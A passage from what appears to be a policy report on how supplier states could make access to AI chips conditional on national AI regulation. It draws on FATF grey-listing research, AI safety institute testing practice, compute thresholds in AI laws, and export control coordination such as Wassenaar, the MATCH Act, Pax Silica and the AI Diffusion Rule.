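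Thailand is weak evidence that the penalty itself caused reform. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) reports that Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them. The downgrade therefore barred the airline from flights it had already chosen to stop.

### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other governments assess a country's laws and how well they work. Its powerful members are evaluated too. The FATF adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

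A country with serious weaknesses may go on one of two public lists. The grey list is for governments that have promised to correct their faults by agreed deadlines. The blacklist is for those that have not made enough progress and are not cooperating. In October 2026 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures in the worst cases.

Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years. The FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. In June 2026 the FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working and would last, and the FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List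 After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports. The FATF warns slower countries before taking further steps. At the meeting where it removed Côte d'Ivoire, it told Vietnam that it would consider such steps unless it saw tangible improvement by February 2027.

Grey-listing imposes no formal restriction on payments. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a country's listing does not by itself oblige them to run extra checks on every customer connected with it. The pressure comes from banks' own caution. A bank that deals with a listed country spends more on compliance and is more likely to get into trouble with its regulator, so it may decide that the business is not worth keeping.

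### What grey-listing costs a country

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows each fell by about 3% of GDP. Kida and Paetzold accounted for other influences on capital flows, such as interest rates, growth and investors' appetite for risk, by using lasso, a statistical method that picks the most relevant controls from a long list.

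Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller effect. Their Inter-American Development Bank paper tries to separate the effect of the listing from changes banks make earlier, while the FATF is still evaluating the country. Using a related machine-learning method, they estimated that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital.

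For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate amounts to about $1.9 billion of lost inflows in a quarter, while Lagarda and Verastegui's amounts to $325 million to $650 million. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui's 2026 paper deliberately leaves out losses that occur before the listing, which a government deciding whether to reform would also care about.

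Earlier results were mixed. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens, which found little systematic effect on bank flows. They also cite Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found in monthly records from the SWIFT payment network that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

Research on the blacklist is no more settled. Case Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated earlier analyses that had found a fall in cross-border bank liabilities. The effect disappeared when they added more complete data, and they found no effect on portfolio investment either. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, combined data from similar unlisted countries to estimate what would have happened without the listing, a technique called the synthetic control method. She found that blacklisting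 significantly lowered GDP per person in some countries. Together, the studies make it likely that listing costs some countries a meaningful amount, but they do not support a single estimate of that cost.

Recovery is also incomplete. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that inflows regain only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The financial gain from reforming once listed is therefore only 40% to 70% of the gain from avoiding the list. Chip sales could recover faster than banking relationships, since a supplier can issue licences again as soon as it is satisfied, but a company that had moved its planned data centre elsewhere might not come back.

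The grey list works through thousands of private banks, each with its own reason to be careful. Chip companies have no comparable reason to refuse a customer in a badly regulated country, because they would not usually be penalized if a dangerous model were trained there. A public list of weak AI regulators would do little to stop chip sales unless supplier governments wrote it into their licensing rules.

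### Compliance on paper

Countries can respond to an audit by passing laws they barely enforce. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that grey-listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies. FATF president Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune.

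Many of these governments lack the money and trained staff to apply a complicated standard, so that figure does not show that they meant to deceive anyone. Grey-listing may also leave them even poorer. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that, in response, the FATF agreed to tailor assessments for countries with low capacity so they can tackle the most important reforms first. The FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last almost six years, also puts more weight on how well a country's system works.

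It is also harder to measure whether the rules reduce crime than whether banks respond to a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering. The same problem would arise with AI, because a government might pass a good law to get chips, and the supplier states could count this as a success without knowing whether developers there had become any safer.

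An auditor could ask for evidence that is harder to fake. This evidence would show whether the regulator has ever found a fault in a developer's safety tests, whether it made the developer correct the fault, and how long that took. It would also show whether the regulator's staff can test a model themselves or rely on the company's own report. ICAO's inspection and enforcement scores rest on similar questions, and these scores have improved least in ten years of audits.

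### The network of AI safety institutes

There are no audits of AI regulators like those carried out by ICAO or the FATF. The nearest thing to a common body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as their priorities. The network cannot require developers to hand over models or governments to change their laws. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network and enforces binding rules, but its power to do so comes from EU law.

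In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety" and more precisely describes the network's work, which is to find reliable ways to measure what AI systems can do.

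In the members' first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text they had supplied. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and more languages. The exercises were mainly meant to compare testing methods, and no government had to act on the results.

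According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it. Evaluators should also explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and check records of the model's answers for errors. They should consider different languages too, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

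Testers should match the test to its purpose. To learn how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands, they have to draw out its best performance, for example by rewriting the instructions many times or giving the model extra software. This process is called elicitation. To learn how the model behaves for ordinary users, they test it under ordinary conditions. Two competent institutes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one put more effort into elicitation.

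Members and companies still disagreed about whether every test should rest on a "risk model", meaning an account of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not settled how much evaluators should publish when the details could help someone misuse a system, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a complete AI product as opposed to the model inside it.

The network has since narrowed some of these gaps. It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which explains how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and improve elicitation, and makes recommendations to independent evaluators. Singapore's institute published advice on testing complete systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible,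 except where details about chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks could be misused.

The network has been working on common methods for measuring models. This work is useful to a future auditor, who could not compare regulators in Tokyo and Ottawa if they measured models differently. To certify governments, members would also have to agree on which test results are unacceptable and what a regulator must do about them.

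### Binding rules on frontier AI

Some governments have set legal requirements on their own. Most use training compute to decide which models to cover, because a developer can estimate it before training without knowing what the model will be able to do.

The EU has the broadest of these laws. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, unless the developer persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU.

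Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers above it that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They do not need the state's approval to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law use the same threshold. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary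 and not legally binding.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no compute threshold or fines, but it lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. The UK has no statute on frontier AI, and AISI tests models by agreement with their developers.

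### A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two and a half times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and offers it everywhere. The model's training compute is five times the EU threshold and half the threshold in the three American states and South Korea.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Threshold | Does the threshold cover this model? |
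|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| Illinois | State frontier AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and decree | 10<sup>26</sup> | No |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | None | No threshold |
| UK | No frontier AI statute | None | No threshold |

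The company has to follow the EU's rules for models with systemic risk if it wants European customers. It could release the same model in California without publishing a safety plan under that state's law.

The answer changes if the company keeps improving the model. California also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train a finished model further. If the company uses another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for this training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the model crosses the state's threshold.

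Governments may also count a model's training compute differently. A recital to the AI Act includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not data generation. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate the data. The EU's total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, while the company could argue that California's is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Two countries could adopt the same compute threshold and still regulate different models, so a common standard would need a common method of counting.

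Negotiators would then have to choose the threshold. A common minimum of 10<sup>25</sup> would require South Korea and the American states to lower their thresholds tenfold. A minimum of 10<sup>26</sup> would let them keep their laws and leave the EU free to be stricter, but a country with no rules for the model in this example could still pass the audit. A minimum of 10<sup>26</sup> would also be ten times the highest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in proposals for international agreements.

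Agreeing on the number would not make the laws equivalent. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, while California mainly requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it. Auditors would have to judge whether both approaches meet the minimum, and ICAO's experience suggests they should look at enforcement before deciding. At the end of 2026 there was little enforcement to examine, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a few months and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

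## How supplier states coordinate their export controls

To act on an audit of a country's AI regulator, supplier states would have to refuse the same sales. Suppose the Dutch government blocks the sale of a chipmaking machine to a foreign company, and the company asks a Japanese manufacturer for a similar one. If the Japanese government allows the sale, whether or not it knows about the Dutch refusal, the Dutch manufacturer loses an order and the buyer still gets a machine.

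### How several governments refuse the same sale

Governments that coordinate their export controls usually start with a shared control list, so that all of them require a licence for the same goods. Each then decides on applications under its own law. When one refuses a sale, it sends the others a denial notice. Under a no-undercut rule, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, a member must consult the government that refused before approving essentially the same sale.

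A control list alone only ensures that an official in each country reviews the application. Officials can still disagree about the same buyer because one has better intelligence or because one country needs the order more. Denial notices help with the difference in intelligence, and the no-undercut rule helps with the commercial pressure, although a buyer can try to get around the rule by asking for a slightly different machine.

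Suppose a sale would earn a supplier state 30, and keeping the goods from the buyer is worth 40 to it. Refusing achieves nothing if another supplier sells instead. With one other supplier, the state should refuse only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will refuse too, since 75% of 40 is 30. With three other suppliers, each 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all three do is only 73%, so the state sells. Denial notices and consultation raise each government's confidence that the others will refuse. They do not help if a supplier values the sale more than keeping the goods from the buyer, because it will then sell unless someone pays or penalises it.

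### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments set up COCOM in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc, and later to China. It had no treaty, but its members agreed on embargo lists. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto.

COCOM ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree on control lists for weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members report refusals to one another, and for the more sensitive goods they also report when they approve a sale that another member recently refused.

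COCOM required its members to agree unanimously before one of them could export a listed item, while Wassenaar requires unanimity to add an item to the control list. A single objection therefore blocked an export under COCOM, but under Wassenaar it leaves every member free to sell the item. If each of 42 members had an independent 2% chance of objecting, a proposal under either rule would pass about 43% of the time.

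Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement makes agreement among members almost impossible on anything with geopolitical consequences, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Members can usually add items to the control list only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. By then, one or two new generations of chips may have been released. Wassenaar's founding document also promises that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A rule that withheld chips from countries with weak AI laws would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

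To avoid Russia's veto, some like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to coordinate controls on goods outside its official lists, an informal practice called "Wassenaar minus one". Each government still needs authority under its own law to impose these controls.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The US controls of October 2022 covered chips and equipment that the multilateral lists did not. The United States had previously blocked sales of its best chips to customers with open ties to the Chinese military but let Chinese commercial firms buy them, so shell companies could buy chips and pass them on to the military. The new controls applied to all of China, so American officials no longer had to identify which civilian buyers were fronts.

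The US controls covered assistance as well as goods. BIS told American citizens and companies that they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American products were involved. It justified this with a power meant for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. US allies have not interpreted their own laws that broadly.

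American officials knew that these controls would weaken if other suppliers did not join. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* recounts. But ASML still sold China older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese foundries can also use to make fairly advanced chips, and Japanese companies sold other equipment there.

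The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023, reportedly as part of a deal with Washington. Japan's took effect in July and required licences for 23 types of equipment. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered ASML's best DUV machines.

Chinese companies bought more chipmaking equipment during the interval. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of these orders probably had nothing to do with the controls, but a 72% increase just before two suppliers restricted exports looks like stockpiling. A safety regime would face the same problem, because a country that expected to lose its certificate could order chips while the suppliers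 were still negotiating.

The new controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers, create lists of banned buyers, or restrict items for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Licensing policies differed too. US officials generally presumed they would refuse a licence for China, while Japan reportedly did not. Two countries with the same control list can therefore let very different amounts through.

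### American control of foreign-made goods

The United States can restrict some foreign sales even when the government of the exporting country would allow them. One standard test is the share of a product's value that comes from controlled American parts. With a 25% threshold, for example, a $100 million machine with $10 million of these parts would fall outside US jurisdiction.

The United States once had to rely on persuasion to stop a sale of chipmaking equipment to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that opposes new controls on allied equipment, describes an ASML machine bound for China during President Trump's first term. The machine had too little American content, so the United States could not simply block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence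 assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

The foreign direct product rule can extend US export controls to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or was made with equipment that is itself such a product. A foundry in Taiwan that uses American tools may therefore need a US licence to sell a chip to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States and contains no American parts.

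BIS expanded the rule in December 2024. It now covers certain chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin circuit, and a circuit counts as US-origin if its manufacturer used American machines. For example, if a South Korean company builds a chipmaking machine with a simple control chip made in Taiwan using an American tool, the company may need a US licence to sell the machine to China. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth.

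Foreign companies have reason to comply because they need American components, software and customers. But an exporter's own government may resent the rule, and a company may look for suppliers outside American jurisdiction. BIS also has to learn about a sale between two foreign companies before it can punish anyone for it.

Washington can also use the rule as leverage. CSIS notes that the United States might exempt South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. Similarly, according to Amuse on X, ASML told shareholders in September 2024 that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export two of its DUV models, because the Netherlands had updated its own controls.

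In an AI safety regime, the rule would let the United States cut off most advanced chips to a badly regulated country without a vote by other suppliers, but it would not make the decision more acceptable to them. The members of O'Keefe's or Belfield's agreement would have little reason to negotiate over standards if the United States could decide alone who received chips.

### What allied governments can do under their own laws

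In early 2025, CSIS compared the United States' legal powers over exports with those of its allies. The allies could control specific goods, but most lacked equivalents to the other American powers.

| What a government might control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Specific goods | Can control goods outside the multilateral lists | Generally can too |
| Named buyers | The Entity List, which includes Huawei and other Chinese chip companies | EU states use sanctions instead; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
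| Particular uses | Includes the production of advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services by citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only weapons of mass destruction under export law; South Korea and Taiwan also use other laws |
| Foreign-made goods | The foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |
| Advanced-chip sales to all of China | Yes | No, except partly in Taiwan |

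A 2019 dispute between Japan and South Korea shows why the power over foreign-made goods matters. Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three groups of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because the controls covered goods leaving Japan, not goods that Japanese companies made elsewhere. Supplier states that withheld chips from a country with weak AI rules could lose control in the same way if a company moved production abroad.

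The Netherlands and Japan imposed their 2023 controls under existing powers. The Netherlands used an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949. Both governments could have acted sooner, so CSIS does not attribute the delay entirely to gaps in the law. It leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will was to blame.

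Enforcement capacity also matters. A licensing office needs people who can tell a harmless machine from one that a foundry could adapt to make advanced chips, and investigators who can trace where a machine went after export. A small office may apply the same control list as BIS but notice far fewer violations.

A safety condition would be a new use of these laws, and they might not support it. Controls on weapons-related uses would not cover a civilian data centre just because its host country regulates AI badly. The EU's public security ground might cover it if a government could show that the data centre's models endangered its own people, but courts and other EU members could reasonably ask for evidence about the particular buyer. Most allies would probably want explicit legislation before refusing a sale because of another country's AI law.

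### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in April 2026, would set a deadline for allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls would cover new equipment for countries such as China, as well as parts and servicing for plants that make advanced chips in those countries.

US officials would identify the equipment that China cannot produce at comparable quality and in volume. They would then ask allied supplier states to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. An ally could use a different legal method, but it would have to refuse roughly the same sales.

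If an ally did not comply, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. The Commerce Department would then extend American jurisdiction to the ally's equipment, either directly or by restricting the American components inside it. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

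U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) follows the same plan with different deadlines.

| Step after enactment | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Judge whether allies match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Maximum extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest possible judgment | 240 days | 300 days |

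The House version would expire after five years and bar officials from using the extension to accept weaker allied controls. The Senate version would require officials to report on positive incentives for allies, and the sponsors call a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

In early December 2026, leaders of both chambers of the US Congress and the relevant committees agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence legislation, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Hindustan Times reported an eight-month deadline for allies, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported 150 days.

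The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". The ministry wants to decide on licences case by case and says export controls are a national responsibility. The EU objected too, according to Amuse on X, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

Servicing is probably the hardest part of the dispute. IO+ says ASML has more than 300 systems in China and Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would take a long time to affect those companies. But IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese plants would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months.

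Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who thinks a servicing ban could backfire because Chinese toolmakers might hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from their data. This is speculation, but how soon the machines would fail without servicing matters to the Dutch. If they failed quickly, a ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers, but if local engineers learned to maintain them, ASML would lose the servicing business and its customers would keep producing.

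The United States weakened its case by letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. IO+ reports that Dutch and German critics accused Washington of selective enforcement. Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to export there, but it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Allies may reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales while American companies keep some of theirs.

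The MATCH Act is structured like the certification proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, but its standard concerns export controls on China, not AI safety. One government would also both write the standard and judge whether other countries meet it, whereas the FAA rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department began Pax Silica, a less coercive, American-led effort to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, perhaps because those two countries took part without signing.

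AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes the Pax Silica declaration as non-binding, which fits its wording. In the text published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and "seek" approaches to supply chain security. They want to reduce excessive dependencies and bring in private money.

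Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, the EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and there were 25 signatories by August. However, many of them mainly buy chips or supply minerals, energy or money, rather than supplying chips.

In a related statement from June 2026, nearly three dozen countries committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This runs counter to what O'Keefe and Belfield want. The statement appears to be the AI Opportunity Statement, which ITIF says 35 countries signed. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, had already promoted a "pro-innovation" approach at India's signing ceremony, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica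 Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten participants went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses the US government's official term, "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that some participants mean artificial intelligence by it.

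The signatories agree that they should work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital networks. The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own export law.

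The declaration's signatories resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five: pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The declaration does not set a timetable for the groups or specify what they should produce.

The declaration contains no control list, denial notices, penalties or no-undercut rule, so no signatory has to refuse a sale because another did. It also does not mention AI safety regulation, tests of models or duties for developers. Its definition of sensitive technology does include items whose "misuse" could pose significant risks to national security. A government could later argue that chips held by a careless AI developer fit this definition, but the declaration does not oblige the other signatories to agree.

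Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to also sign the agreement the following week. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* named the three countries but not the Commission. None of the four appears to have signed by early December.

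Many observers saw the declaration as a move against China. A source familiar with it told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text does not single out China and that Pax Silica does not aim to exclude any country. The Chinese foreign ministry nevertheless said it opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to VOA.

### Prospects for a joint regime

Governments ran an effective embargo through COCOM without a treaty, so the lack of binding language does not rule out a joint regime. The ten signatories also include the United States, Japan and South Korea, all important suppliers.

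The Netherlands appears not to have signed Pax Silica. Taiwan had only guest status at the launch, according to Elcano, and did not sign in San Francisco. American law covers many of both countries' exports, but their governments would still have to share information and investigate violations. Because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates import chips, their signatures may make it easier to stop resales, but they cannot replace Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation.

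The MATCH Act could strengthen or weaken cooperation among the suppliers. In the earlier example, a supplier gave up 30 to gain something worth 40 only if the others also refused to sell. A credible threat of American controls reduces what the supplier can expect to earn by selling. It then gives up less by refusing, so it needs less confidence that the others will refuse too. But an ally that joins under threat has a reason to make itself less vulnerable to future threats. In December 2026, ASML and seven other large European companies launched a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on both the United States and China (IO+, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition*, 2026). The coalition has other causes too, and European chip designers could not quickly remove American technology from the supply chain.

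Turning the group into an AI safety regime would be harder than turning it into another COCOM. Members already share a concern about sensitive technology reaching hostile states, and their working groups could build a control list around it. They have not agreed that a friendly country should lose access to chips because its AI regulator is weak. The United States has encouraged member governments to avoid strict AI regulation, and it would have to ask those same governments to punish another country for avoiding it.

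The supply chain working group could begin by having its members notify one another when they refuse to license AI chips or chipmaking equipment, giving the buyer's name and the reason for the refusal. They could do this without a new treaty or a common view of AI safety, though some might first need to change their rules on confidential business information. If members later agreed on safety conditions for chip sales, they could use the same notices to report refusals based on those conditions.

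## How access to chips is made conditional

The United States already attaches many conditions to exports of AI chips. Between January 2025 and November 2026, it told foreign data centres to identify their customers and exporters to submit chips to American laboratories for testing, and it gave two Emirati companies a deadline to become American companies. It also rewarded governments for tightening their export controls. None of these measures required a government to regulate the safety of AI.

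### How a licence becomes leverage

Whether an exporter gets a licence depends on the government's review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant a licence unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption. BIS can also drop the licence requirement for recipients that it names in its regulations.

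Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of approval for a country that ignores a condition and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance for a country that meets it. Access to chips worth *v* adds only (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *v* to a country's expected benefit from regulating. If meeting the condition raises the chance from 20% to 90%, it is worth 70% of *v*. If the chance would be 85% anyway, it is worth only 5% of *v*. A supplier therefore loses leverage if it readily approves exports before a country meets the condition, or if it refuses so often for other reasons that a country gains little from complying.

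A condition about national AI rules would have to apply to a whole country, so that all its companies gained or lost access to chips together. An exporter can certify facts about its own sale, and a data centre can promise to screen its customers, but neither can promise that a parliament will pass a law.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS made its broadest attempt to set such terms in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule partly by the dangers of AI itself, arguing that capable models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

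The rule sorted countries into three groups. Exporters needed no licence to supply 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. Most countries fell in between, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out how many chips buyers in those countries could have.

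| Buyer in the middle group | Limit, in advanced chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer with a small order | About 1,700 | None; no licence needed |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 50,000 | A licence |
| The same, if the government signs an arrangement with Washington | 100,000 | Align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States |
| A company with "national verified end user" status | 320,000 over two years | High standards of security and trust |

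According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the small-order exemption was 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. That is about 1,700 H100s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the 320,000-chip allowance required commitments on physical and cyber security that the US government could verify. American cloud companies could build data centres in most countries without separate licences if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

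The 100,000-chip cap is the closest the United States has come to trading chips for changes in another government's policy. The White House said the arrangements tied to this cap would promote "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI". Negotiators might have included safety testing among those values, but the fact sheet lists only export controls, clean energy and technology security.

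A government that signed an arrangement gained 50,000 chips for its country, but a single company that secured its data centres could buy 320,000, even if its government changed nothing. Once a country's largest AI firm had qualified, the government would have had little reason to negotiate.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) found other weaknesses in the rule. Middle-group countries had no route into the group of close allies, which would have been the largest possible reward. A buyer could also create several shell organisations and order up to 1,700 chips through each without a licence, or 17,000 chips through ten of them. The article recommended reducing the limit to about 300.

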